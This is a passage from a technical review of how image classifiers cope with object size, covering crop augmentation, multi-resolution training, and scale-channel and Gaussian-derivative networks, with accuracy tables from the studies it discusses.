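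On ordinary ImageNet pictures, top-1 accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.2%. To test smaller objects, Arar and colleagues added 64, 128, 256 or 512 pixels of blurred padding to each validation picture, so that the usual preprocessing shrank the picture itself. They plotted relative robustness at each padding width but did not publish the accuracies. With AutoAugment alone, accuracy fell sharply at the wider paddings. The network trained with InAugment also lost accuracy but did much better. It also did better when they padded with black or with tiled copies of the picture. With black padding, the network trained on AutoAugment alone tended to label the pictures "television".

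Even the widest padding probably showed the network objects at sizes it had already seen in training. If the padding goes on all four sides of a 500 by 375 photograph, the picture's shorter side is about 191, 152, 108 or 69 pixels after resizing. A training patch that covers most of a photograph and is shrunk to 134, 80 or 48 pixels shows the object about as small as the two widest paddings do. The padding test is therefore mostly evidence that a network can handle small objects after training on small copies.

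It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the change in size, because pasted patches hide parts of the picture, which can itself help training. On CIFAR-100, which has 32-pixel pictures in 100 classes, pasting a 12-pixel patch at its original size gave 76.78% accuracy, and enlarging it to 24 pixels gave 77.73%. But a 24-pixel patch pasted at its original size gave 77.90%, so copying a larger patch helped as much as enlarging a small one. Arar and colleagues did not run the padding test on a network trained with patches that kept their size.

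### Classes that lose accuracy

A crop keeps the label of the whole photograph even if it misses the labelled object. Wu, Yan and colleagues warned in *Deep Image* (2015) that small crops from large images could mislead a network in this way. Training on random crops still raises average accuracy, but it lowers accuracy on some classes.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, showed that training settings chosen for the best average accuracy can sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then used it on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Adding random crops to the ImageNet training cut accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that doesn't depend on image content, also hurt some classes, so the problem is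 not specific to cropping.

Bouchacourt and colleagues compared five ResNet-18s trained with random resized crop with five trained on central crops, which makes 25 pairs. On average, random resized crop lowered accuracy on 12.3% of ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell in every pair for three classes, by an average of 22 points for cassette players, 21 for maillots (a type of swimsuit), and 4 for palaces.

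Much of the accuracy that some classes lose when crops can be very small comes from the labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, trained ResNet-50s with different lower limits on the crop's area. At the standard limit of 8%, the 50 worst-affected classes were about 5 points less accurate than with milder cropping. When they accepted any label that human reviewers judged correct for the image, the loss was only 1 point. For barn spiders, lowering the limit from 70% to 8% reduced accuracy on the original labels from 63% to 47%, but accuracy on the reviewed labels was highest at 8%.

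With the reviewed labels, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, compared with 83 on the original labels. These counts probably overstate the harm a little, because each class has only 50 validation images and Kirichenko and colleagues compared the 8% result with the best result at any setting, which is likely to be high partly by chance.

They attribute the losses to overlap between classes. A tight crop of a car can look like a typical picture of a wheel, so the network learns to answer "car" when shown a wheel. About 53% of the confusions they examined were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between things that appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% were between labels that mean nearly the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

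If this explanation is right, preserving accuracy on images of wheels requires cropping images of cars less. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by finding the 50 classes that the network wrongly predicted more often as cropping got stronger, then cropping images of those classes less. The table gives top-1 accuracy (%).

| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8% of the area, every class | 76.79 | 53.93 |
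| At least 60% of the area, every class | 74.65 | 59.11 |
| At least 8%, but no random cropping for classes that it harms | 76.11 | 43.02 |
| At least 8%, but milder for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.68 | 56.34 |

Exempting the harmed classes from cropping, which Balestriero and colleagues had tried earlier, lowered those classes' accuracy by 11 points. Kirichenko and colleagues instead cropped the over-predicted classes less, which raised the harmed classes' accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. They used validation results to choose both the classes and the settings, so the gain might be smaller on new photographs.

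Scale invariance may be undesirable for some tasks, because size and detail can identify a class. van Noord and Postma trained four networks to name the artist of a print, using 58,630 prints by 210 artists. Each network was trained on 224-pixel crops from prints resized to a different size, with the shorter side ranging from 256 to 2,048 pixels. The best single network scored 75.7%, and averaging the predictions of all four raised this to 82.1%. Averaging several networks usually helps anyway, but the scores for individual artists also differed sharply with image size. For the prints of Abraham Genoels, the network trained at the smallest size scored 87%, while those trained at the two largest sizes scored zero.

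### From better accuracy to scale invariance

A network can become more accurate at the sizes it trained on without becoming scale invariant. It may have learned a separate set of filters for each size, which would not help at a size absent from its training data. It may also have become a better classifier in general, or more tolerant of missing parts, since a crop cuts off part of the scene whenever it enlarges the rest.

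Bouchacourt and colleagues tested for invariance by enlarging the centre of each validation image by a random amount, up to six times in width. The network had been trained with random resized crop on enlargements of up to about 3.5 times, so an invariant network should have kept its accuracy up to that point. Its accuracy began to fall at the smallest enlargements, though more slowly than that of a network trained without augmentation, and they concluded that the network might be only partially invariant. But enlarging the centre also cuts off the edges of the image, and even a scale-invariant network would lose accuracy once the crop removed the object or the parts that identify it. The test therefore cannot determine whether the network was invariant.

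A better control would leave a gap in the training sizes. One network would train on pictures whose objects fill 20% to 40% or 60% to 80% of the frame's width, and a comparison network would train on objects at a single size. The objects, backgrounds, positions and training time would be the same for both. Both would then be tested on whole objects at 50%, inside the gap, and at 10%, below the training range, with equal detail at both sizes. If varied sizes teach scale invariance, the first network should clearly outperform the second at both test sizes and give each object the same label as its size changes. A lead at 50% alone could mean only that the network had learned to interpolate between familiar sizes.

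To test whether the invariance is general, one could train a network on dogs at every size but teapots at only one, then test it on smaller teapots. If it recognises them, it has transferred what it learned about size from one class to another. Random cropping can't produce such training pictures, because it changes size, position and visible content together. *ForAug* (2025) comes closer by separating objects from their backgrounds and recombining them with explicit control over the background, position and size.

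## Training at several resolutions

Random crops vary the size of objects but not the size of the input array, so the network trains with a fixed number of grid cells or tokens. Multi-resolution training varies the array size as well. Engineers can instead train the network as usual and then adjust it to the input size it will be used on, which takes less compute and is a useful baseline for the other methods.

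### Refitting the last layers

Touvron and colleagues recovered some of ResNet-50's accuracy on resized images by retraining only the classifier and the last batch normalisation for 60 more epochs (passes through the training set). For this stage, they replaced random crops of the training images with the central crop used in testing and resized the images to the test size. The table gives top-1 accuracy (%) for a ResNet-50 first trained at 224 pixels.

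| Layers refitted | 64 | 224 | 288 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Classifier | 40.6 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| Classifier and last batch normalisation | 41.7 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 79.0 |

The 224-pixel column is a control. Sixty more epochs at the original size add 0.1 points, so the extra training does not improve the network in general. Accuracy rises 2 points, from 77.0% to 79.0%. Larger test images alone account for 1.4 points, and the refit adds the other 0.6 by moving the best test size from 288 pixels to 384. Nearly all of the refit's effect comes from the classifier.

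The refit takes little computation because the backward pass, which computes the weight changes, stops after the last layers. On one graphics processor (GPU), training at 224 pixels and refitting at 384 took 151.5 hours. Training at 384 from the start took 348.5 hours and gave a less accurate network. Testing at 384 pixels still takes almost three times as many calculations per picture as testing at 224. The method also lets engineers train on small pictures. A network trained at 128 pixels scored 75.7% at 224 before the refit and 77.1% after it, matching the network trained at 224.

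A refit suits one test size, so a camera system whose pictures vary would need a set of final layers for each size.

### MixSize

Hoffer, Weinstein and colleagues (2019), in *Mix & Match*, put the variation into the training itself. Their method, MixSize, runs like this:

1. At each step, draw an image size S at random from a fixed list in which every size has its own probability.
2. Choose the number of pictures in the batch, B, and the number of differently augmented copies of each picture, D, so that S²·B·D stays roughly constant. Every step then needs about the same computation and memory.
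3. Resize the batch to S, compute the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights), and rescale its length before updating the weights.
4. After training, recompute the means and variances in the batch normalisation layers separately for each test size, by running a few hundred batches of training pictures through the network. No weights change.

The rescaling in the third step, which they call gradient smoothing, deals with noise. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the variance of the gradient was about twice as large for 24-pixel pictures as for 32-pixel ones after the first epoch, and 36 times as large by the end. MixSize keeps a running average of the gradient's length,

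ḡₜ = α·ḡₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)·gₜ,

where gₜ is the length at step t and α sets how slowly the average moves. It then multiplies the gradient by ḡₜ/gₜ, so that all steps have a similar length whatever the size of the pictures.

For ImageNet, Hoffer and colleagues tried several lists of image sizes and kept one averaging 144 pixels. The batch sizes below follow from the rule in step 2, starting from 256 images at 224 pixels.

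| Image size | Probability | Pictures per batch | Copies per picture, if the batch keeps 256 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 196 | about 1 |
| 224 | 0.1 | 256 | 1 |
| 128 | 0.6 | 784 | about 3 |
| 96 | 0.2 | about 1,390 | about 5 |

When the rule enlarges the batch, the network processes more than 90% of images at 128 pixels or less, because small sizes are sampled often and use large batches.

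The case for training at several resolutions rests on the idea that small pictures give nearly the same gradient as large ones for less computation. Hoffer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.2 between the gradients for 32-pixel and 24-pixel versions of the same CIFAR-10 picture after the first epoch, against 0.086 for two different pictures. They call this correlation strong, but 0.2 is low, and it had fallen to 0.03 by the end of training.

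Small images take less computation to train on, and the savings can be used for larger batches, which shorten training, or for more copies of each image, which keep the number of steps the same. For ResNet-50 tested at 224 pixels, fixed-size training reached 76.40% accuracy in 450,000 steps. Mixed sizes with larger batches reached 76.61% in 169,000 steps, and mixed sizes with extra copies reached 78.04% in 450,000 steps.

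Hoffer and colleagues then took the network trained with extra copies and tested it at sizes from 32 to 416 pixels. It scored 76.43% at 160 pixels, matching the fixed-size network's 76.4% at 224 with about half the calculations. A network trained on a second list of sizes, averaging 208 pixels, beat the fixed-size one at every size they tested.

### What the MixSize comparison leaves open

Hoffer and colleagues measured the 76.43% after recalibrating the network's batch normalisation for 160-pixel images, using 200 batches. They did not recalibrate the fixed-size network, because doing so lowered its accuracy. This is a fair comparison of each network at its best, but a single frozen network did not produce the whole curve. They describe the gain from recalibrating mixed-size networks as considerable but do not list the accuracies before recalibration, so it is unknown how much recalibration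 contributed.

Most of the 1.6-point gain at 224 pixels probably comes from the extra copies of each picture and the larger number of steps in this version. Its batches hold three copies of each picture on average, and extra copies help a network even when the size never changes. Touvron and colleagues used them to raise ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. With larger batches in place of copies, mixing sizes added only 0.2 points on ImageNet.

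Hoffer and colleagues report 78.04% at 224 pixels in one experiment and 77.14% in another, for what appears to be the same training, and do not explain the difference.

Touvron and colleagues' fixed-size networks are a rough control because they were also trained on several copies of each picture, though for 120 epochs instead of 90. Their ResNet-50 trained only at 160 pixels scored 77.3% when tested at 224, about the same as the mixed-size network in the second experiment. When tested at 160 pixels, it scored 75.1%, 1.3 points less than the mixed-size network. So training at one well-chosen small size can work as well as mixing sizes for tests at 224 pixels, but the mixed-size network's weights also do well at 160.

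The difference is similar at the upper end. At 288 pixels, a third MixSize network with an average training size of 224 pixels reached 79.27%, while Touvron and colleagues' network, trained only at 224 pixels, reached 78.4% without a refit.

On CIFAR's small images, mixing sizes gave clearer gains without any extra copies. A wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 79.85% to 83.08% with larger batches and 30% fewer training steps. Hoffer and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. As expected of a regulariser, mixing sizes raised training error but lowered test error.

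### Samplers that trade batch size for resolution

Nunez, Merth and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Multi-scale Data Samplers for Vision Applications*, tested the regularisation idea more thoroughly. A sampler is the part of the training software that decides which pictures go into each batch and at what size. Theirs adjusts the batch by the same rule as MixSize: if the reference batch has B pictures of H by W pixels, a batch at Hₜ by Wₜ pixels has

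Bₜ = B · HW / (HₜWₜ)

pictures. Sizes range from 128 to 320 pixels. Each GPU draws its own size, so one weight update combines gradients from several resolutions.

A second version adds a curriculum that starts by multiplying every size in the list by 0.75, then raises the factor along a cosine curve until it reaches 1 halfway through training. The table compares four ways of training ResNet-101 on ImageNet, with resource use given relative to ordinary training.

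| Sampler | Peak memory | Computation | Weight updates | Training time | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One size, fixed batch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 81.31 |
| Several sizes, fixed batch | 2.23 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 81.01 |
| Several sizes, variable batch | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 81.66 |
| The same, with curriculum | 1.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 81.53 |

Training at mixed resolutions with a fixed batch size takes more computation and memory than ordinary training, because the largest images dominate both. With a variable batch size, each step takes the same amount of computation, but there are fewer steps. If the sampler chose only between 128 and 320 pixels, equally often, a 128-pixel batch would hold 784 images and a 320-pixel batch about 125, so 86% of the images would be processed at 128 pixels. Training time falls by less than computation does.

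The accuracy gain from mixing sizes mostly disappears once ordinary training is well regularised. Nunez and colleagues trained each version with different strengths of dropout, which sets random values in the classifier's input to zero, and stochastic depth, which skips random blocks of the network. With neither, the variable-batch sampler was 0.35 points more accurate. With the best settings for each, single-size training reached 81.81% and the sampler 81.91%. That difference is within the variation between repeated trainings of the same network, which had standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.32 points. The sampler's networks also lost less accuracy when weight decay was set too high, which also suggests that mixing sizes has some of the same effect as the usual regularisers.

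Training at several resolutions does not always help. On a single GPU, ordinary training reached 80.15% and the variable-batch sampler reached 79.01%. Nunez and colleagues suggest that the network learns better when each update combines several resolutions, which requires several GPUs. But their single-GPU networks also trained for 150 epochs instead of 600, and regularisation tends to help more in long training, so the shorter training could equally be the reason. Results also varied by architecture. RegNetY-16GF, another convolutional network, gained 1.3 points from the variable-batch sampler and ResNet-50 gained 0.6, while the small MobileNetV2 lost 0.3.

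The networks trained on several sizes were less sensitive to changes in test resolution than the single-size network. Nunez and colleagues published this result only as a plot, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. They also found that the networks trained on several sizes were more accurate on three sets of unusual or differently collected photographs. Better regularisation may explain some of this gain in accuracy, but it does not explain the lower sensitivity to resolution well, since dropout and stochastic depth do not change the size of the objects in the training pictures.

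### How resolutions affect one another

Both methods evaluate a network mainly by its average result. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) compares the shared network's accuracy at each resolution with that of a separate network trained only at that resolution, which shows where sharing one network lowers accuracy.

"Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition" (Wang et al., 2020) resizes every training picture to 224, 192, 160, 128 and 96 pixels and sends all five versions through one network in the same step. The versions share all the convolutions and the classifier, but each size has its own batch normalisation layers. Sharing those layers as well lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points at 224 pixels and 2.3 at 96, because statistics averaged over five sizes fit the largest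 and smallest badly. Hoffer and colleagues address the same problem by recalibrating the statistics after training.

The table gives top-1 accuracy (%) for ResNet-50. The last column is for training with distillation, in which the network also learns to match its own better predictions.

| Test size | Trained at 224 only | A separate network for each size | One network, five sizes | One network, five sizes, distillation |
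|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| 192 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| 160 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.9 | 77.9 |
| 128 | 66.8 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| 96 | 54.9 | 70.7 | 70.2 | 72.7 |

Training on five sizes together improves accuracy at every size except the smallest, 96 pixels, where accuracy falls by half a point. Wang and colleagues also found a drop at 96 pixels, of just over a point, in the other two networks they tried, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2.

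Training ResNet-18 on both 224-pixel and 96-pixel versions of images raised its accuracy at 224 pixels from 71.0% to 72.6% but lowered its accuracy at 96 pixels from 62.6% to 61.8%. One proposed explanation is the train-test mismatch, in which objects are larger on average in training than in testing. Adding 96-pixel versions to a network that trains at 224 pixels introduces smaller objects, which brings the average object size closer to that in testing. Adding 224-pixel versions to a network that trains at 96 pixels makes the average training object even larger, which increases the mismatch.

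If the mismatch causes the interaction, reducing the mismatch should weaken it. Wang and colleagues tested this by raising the smallest crop from 8% of the picture's area to 30%, which makes training objects smaller on average and closer in size to test objects. Both the gains at high resolutions and the loss at the lowest resolution shrank.

Distillation then recovers the accuracy lost at 96 pixels. The network averages its five sets of scores using learned weights, and an additional loss term pushes each resolution's prediction towards that average and towards the predictions made at higher resolutions. The average can be more accurate than the prediction at any single resolution because the network misclassifies different pictures at different resolutions. Among separately trained ResNet-18s, the 96-pixel network correctly classified 5.2% of validation pictures that the 192-pixel network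 got wrong. Some of that disagreement would arise between any two separately trained networks, even at the same resolution.

Wang and colleagues ran a control that other studies of multi-resolution training lack. They replaced the five sizes with five random crops at one size, kept the distillation, and trained a ResNet-18 this way for each size. Subtracting the results from one another splits the total gain into three parts, in percentage points.

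| Test size | Separate network (%) | Gain from five crops at one size | Further gain from using five sizes | Further gain from resizing one shared crop | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 71.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 |
| 192 | 69.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 72.2 |
| 160 | 68.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 71.1 |
| 128 | 66.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.7 |
| 96 | 62.6 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 64.1 |

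Extra crops and distillation at a fixed resolution would have produced about half of the gain at the larger sizes. Varying the resolution adds about one more point at those sizes but slightly hurts at 96 pixels. Giving the network the same crop at several sizes helps most at 96 pixels, because the prediction for a large, clear version can guide the prediction for the small one.

Processing one picture at five sizes takes about 2.8 times the computation of processing it at 224 pixels. Both kinds of network trained for 120 epochs, so part of the advantage over a single network comes from the extra computation. However, five crops at 224 pixels would take five times the computation of one, and they gained less than the five sizes did.

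The five-size ResNet-50 also does well on some sizes absent from its training. At 64 pixels it scores 61.1%, close to the 63.2% of Touvron and colleagues' network trained at that size. It is weaker above its training range, falling from 79.3% at 224 pixels to 75.8% at 448, while Touvron and colleagues' network trained only at 224 falls from 77.0% to 76.6%. Training on smaller images extended the range of sizes on which the network works well, but only at the lower end.

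### Varying the number of tokens

The number of tokens a transformer receives depends on the size of the picture and the size of the patches cut from it. FlexiViT, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, varies the patch size. Each training step draws a random patch size and resizes the position embeddings and the weights that turn patches into tokens to match. The trained model can run faster with large patches or more accurately with small ones. NaViT, which Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues introduced in 2023, varies the pictures instead. It packs the tokens of several pictures into one sequence, so pictures of different sizes and shapes can share a batch without first being converted to squares of the same size.

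The variable-batch sampler had mixed results on transformers. It raised the accuracy of a base-size vision transformer from 79.76% to 80.12% with 24% less computation, but lowered that of Swin-S, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, from 82.93% to 82.35%. The curriculum did worse on both, lowering the vision transformer's accuracy to 78.44%. Nunez and colleagues suspect that the small images at the start of training are the cause. The smallest are 96 pixels wide and divide into only 36 patches of 16 × 16 pixels.

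In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tried to make DINOv2's features depend less on a patch's position in the image. They replaced its learned position embeddings with a penalty on the distance between patches and fine-tuned the model to reproduce the original features. Fine-tuning ran for 15 epochs at 224 pixels and then 5 epochs at 518.

Without the second stage, the model failed to separate regions of a picture when the resolution changed. Pawlowsky and colleagues show this by colouring each patch according to the main directions in which the features vary. In a photograph of a cat, the head and body have clearly different colours across a range of resolutions for the model trained at both sizes, but not for the one trained only at 224 pixels.

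In the most informative comparison, a model with no position information also improved after the second stage, even though it had no position embeddings to adjust. Pawlowsky and colleagues conclude that the stage mainly teaches the network to handle the changed ratio between patch and object, since each 14-pixel patch covers a smaller part of the object when a picture is enlarged. This fits Bruce's finding that extra tokens alone account for only a small part of the accuracy that transformers lose on enlarged images. Pawlowsky's evidence is thin, though, because it consists of pictures of features without accuracy figures, and the second stage also adds five epochs of training. The benefit has an upper limit, since the fine-tuned model's features lost their coherence at 1,246 pixels, about 2.4 times the largest training size.

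### Small pictures as training data

Adapting a large pretrained model to small images by changing its weights may damage what it already does well. Pathak and colleagues compared such models on low-resolution images and proposed LR-TK0, which avoids this problem by freezing the pretrained weights and training only a set of added tokens for low-resolution input.

Ordinary fine-tuning on mixed resolutions gives no such protection. *Res-Bench* (2025) tests how well multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, handle changes in resolution. It reports that fine-tuning one such model on mixed resolutions helped on some tasks and hurt on others, a difference that an average over tasks would hide.

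Some images may also be available only at low resolution, for example because a hospital or wearable device reduced them to save storage or protect privacy. Frehr, Pontoppidan and colleagues (2026), in *On What We Can Learn from Low-Resolution Data*, asked whether training on such images improves a network that will be used only at full resolution. Each of their training images exists at only one resolution, so the network never receives the same image at two sizes.

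In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a share of the training pictures stayed at 32 pixels and the rest were reduced to 8 pixels, with testing at 32. With 10% of the pictures at full size, a small vision transformer reached 73.4% accuracy and a ResNet-18 reached 77.5%, both better than with the full-size pictures alone. The gain shrank as the full-size share grew. These results come from a schedule that reduces the weight of the small pictures as training proceeds. With equal weights throughout, the transformer reached only 69.2%.

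To test whether the small pictures were merely regularising the network, Frehr and colleagues trained networks with and without them at twelve strengths of weight decay, from 0.001 to 2.5. At every strength, the networks trained only on full-size pictures fell short of the best result with small pictures added. Weight decay therefore cannot substitute for the small pictures, though another regulariser might. The gain more likely comes from new content, because the small pictures are 45,000 additional labelled photographs. Frehr and colleagues did not report a network trained on the original 5,000 pictures plus reduced copies of them, which would show what the change of size contributes by itself.

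They also tried to calculate how much a picture loses as training data when it shrinks. They define its influence as the change that adding it makes to the probability distribution of the trained weights, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. If x_h is the full-size picture and x_l the reduced one, the ratio of their influences is approximately

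KL_h / KL_l ≈ Var[ℓ(θ, x_h)] / Var[ℓ(θ, x_l)],

where ℓ is the loss on the picture and the variance runs over the weights θ that training might produce. A picture on which differently trained networks disagree most has the most to teach.

In a simulation with 10,000 small networks and two classes of CIFAR-10, full-size pictures had 1%, 4% and 13% more influence than versions missing the finest one, two and three bands of detail, respectively. These figures probably understate the value of detail for a task like ImageNet, because the simulation first compressed every picture to ten numbers, which would remove most fine detail from both versions.

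The most realistic test used photographs of skin lesions from six medical centres. One centre kept 10% of its photographs at 224 pixels, and the other five supplied theirs at 56 pixels. Accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 33.9% to 56.6% for the transformer and from 32.6% to 48.4% for the ResNet-18. Blurring the other centres' photographs or adding noise before shrinking them changed these results by less than 2.5 percentage points.

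When the first centre kept more of its own pictures, the transformer's gains levelled off or reversed as the other centres donated more small pictures. Much of this decline disappeared when those centres supplied full-size pictures instead. Small pictures from the same source had helped the transformer on CIFAR, so Frehr and colleagues attribute the decline to the combination of low resolution and differences between the centres. The ResNet-18 was less affected by this combination.

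## Scale invariance built into the network

A network trained at several sizes has to learn from examples that a large dog and a small dog share a label. The alternative is to build this into the network's structure, so that training on objects of one size is enough. Convolution already does this for position, and researchers have extended the idea to size mainly by running one network on several rescaled copies of the image or by applying rescaled copies of its kernels to a single image.

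### From scale covariance to scale invariance

Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) work out the theory for rescaled images in a study of how convolutional networks cope with sizes absent from training. Let φ be a network and let S_s f be the image f enlarged s times (shrunk, if s is below 1). A scale-channel network runs φ on many rescaled copies, with the same weights each time, and keeps the output for each copy in its own channel:

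Γf(s) = φ(S_s f).

Suppose the picture arrives already enlarged t times. Enlarging it by t and then by s is the same as enlarging it by st, so

Γ(S_t f)(s) = φ(S_s S_t f) = φ(S_st f) = Γf(st).

When the input is resized, the outputs keep their values but move to other channels. If a picture doubles in width, the channel that enlarges it twofold now returns what the fourfold channel returned before. Resizing therefore shifts the response by a known amount along a scale axis, a property called scale covariance or, in many papers, scale equivariance.

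A covariant network can still change its answer with size, because a later layer might treat the channels differently. Taking the largest output over all channels prevents this:

max_s Γ(S_t f)(s) = max_s Γf(st) = max_s Γf(s).

The last step works because multiplying every scale in the set by t gives back the same set. An average over the channels is invariant for the same reason.

Exact scale invariance would require a network to cover infinitely many scales. Four quarter turns return an image to its original orientation, so a network can cover all quarter-turn rotations with four channels. Repeated enlargement never returns an image to its original size, and a real network can cover only finitely many scales, so its invariance is approximate and limited to a range of sizes.

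### Scale channels tested on rescaled digits

Jansson and Lindeberg tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in 28-pixel images. They rescaled the images to 17 widths from 14 to 224 pixels and placed them in a 112-pixel frame, cropping those that were too large. Each network trained on 50,000 digits of a single size, and they measured its accuracy on 10,000 other digits at every size. They compared a standard convolutional network with four scale-channel designs:

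- *FovConc* joins the outputs of all channels into one long vector, and a further layer learns how to combine them.
- *SWMax* slides the shared network across the whole of each rescaled copy and takes the largest response over all positions and channels.
- *FovMax* and *FovAvg* apply the shared network only to a central window of fixed size in each copy, then take the maximum or the average over the channels.

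In the last two designs, the window on an enlarged copy covers the center of the picture in fine detail, and the window on a shrunken copy covers more of the picture at a coarser resolution. Jansson and Lindeberg call this foveated processing, after the small area of the retina where human vision is sharpest. FovConc and SWMax follow earlier scale-channel networks.

The table gives accuracy (%) after training on 56-pixel digit images. Guessing would score about 10%.

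| Network | 14 px | 28 px | 40 px | 56 px | 79 px | 112 px | 224 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.4 | 53.6 | 95.5 | 99.4 | 90.3 | 40.9 | 16.7 |
| FovConc | 9.5 | 46.7 | 94.8 | 99.4 | 89.4 | 39.8 | 13.1 |
| SWMax | 91.9 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 93.1 | 41.5 |
| FovMax | 98.8 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 75.9 |
| FovAvg | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 88.5 |

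The standard network is accurate only within a factor of about 1.4 of its training size. FovConc does no better, even though its channels share weights. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021), in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks*, attribute FovConc's result to the layer that combines the channels. That layer is not constrained to give the same answer when the responses move to other channels, and training at one size does not teach it to.

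SWMax generalises much better but loses accuracy at both ends of the scale range. On an enlarged copy, its sliding window passes over fragments of the digit that never appeared in training. Part of an 8 might produce a strong response for 3, which then becomes the maximum.

Size barely affects the accuracy of the foveated networks until the frame cuts off the digit. Even when trained on 112-pixel images, FovAvg scores 97.7% on images an eighth as wide. For test images between 28 and 112 pixels, the choice of training size changes the accuracy of either foveated network by less than half a percentage point.

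The channels also have to be close enough together. When neighbouring channels differed by a factor of 2, FovMax scored 97.6% on 40-pixel images, which fall between two channels. With a factor of √2 it scored 99.3%, and a finer spacing added almost nothing.

### Networks built from Gaussian derivatives

The second approach keeps the image fixed and rescales the kernels. For continuous images the two approaches are equivalent, as Jansson and Lindeberg prove, but kernels are easier to rescale if they come from a formula. Lindeberg's group builds them from the Gaussian, a bell-shaped blur g of width σ. Its first derivatives respond to edges, and its second derivatives respond to lines and spots. Up to second order there are five such shapes in two dimensions, and each kernel is a weighted sum of them:

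w(x; σ) = Σ_α C_α σ^|α| ∂^α g(x; σ).

Here α says which derivative is meant, |α| is its order, and the network learns the weights C_α. (The published formula also has a fixed constant for each term.)

The factor σ^|α| makes the responses comparable across sizes. Doubling a picture's width and height halves its first derivatives and divides its second derivatives by four. If σ also doubles, the factor doubles for first derivatives and quadruples for second derivatives, so the response at the corresponding point is unchanged and the layer is scale covariant.

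Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, prove that scale invariance still holds when the network has the shortcut connections of a ResNet. A shortcut adds a block's input to its output point by point, which does not depend on size. The shortcuts let them train networks with 18 layers, compared with six in the group's earlier version. The layers have no strides, which avoids the aliasing that strides cause. The full network has six channels that share learned weights but have different starting widths σ, from 0.35 to 2 pixels, each √2 times the last. It then pools over the channels with a maximum, a smoothed maximum or an average.

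The networks were trained at one size and tested at nine, from half to double the training size. At the training size, accuracy was 94.3% on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), 92.2% to 92.5% on CIFAR-10, and 88.2% to 89.5% on STL-10 (96-pixel photographs in ten classes, taken from ImageNet). The ranges for CIFAR-10 and STL-10 come from the choice of pooling.

Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST stayed nearly constant, with a small drop at the smallest sizes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also changed fairly little with size, and on enlarged pictures it was up to about 12 points higher than with the earlier six-layer networks. On STL-10, networks that used either kind of maximum lost no accuracy when the pictures doubled in size. When the pictures shrank to half size, accuracy fell by 9 to 11.5 points.

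A control with one channel shows that covariant kernels are not enough for scale invariance without several channels to pool over. The control has the same kinds of layer and the same number of weights as the multi-channel network, and its training differed only in using larger batches. Its accuracy dropped sharply on all three datasets as the test size moved away from the training size. The drop was gentler on STL-10, probably because its training photographs already show objects at various sizes.

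Perzanowski and Lindeberg also recorded which channel contributed most to each answer. The width σ of that channel grew in proportion to the size of the picture, as the theory predicts, although the pattern was less sharp on STL-10.

Two choices in the STL-10 experiment favour the method. The experimenters removed about 10% of the original pictures, including most that were blurry, poorly lit, obscured or badly off-centre. For this dataset only, they also added the undifferentiated Gaussian to the five shapes, which raised accuracy by about 3 points at the training size and 6 at double that size. On the other two datasets, the same change lowered accuracy on small pictures. The proof of covariance holds with or without the extra term, so it gives no reason to prefer either version.

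### Comparisons with scale augmentation

A flat curve after training at one size is impressive, but in practice an engineer could train an ordinary network on many sizes. Jansson and Lindeberg compared the two kinds of network after training on digit images of random widths between 28 and 112 pixels. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Network | Training widths | 14 px | 20 px | 28 px | 56 px | 112 px | 158 px | 224 px |
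|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28 to 112 | 67.3 | 93.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 81.3 | 38.2 |
| FovConc | 28 to 112 | 70.5 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 72.1 |
| FovAvg | 56 only | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 88.5 |
| FovAvg | 28 to 112 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 88.2 |

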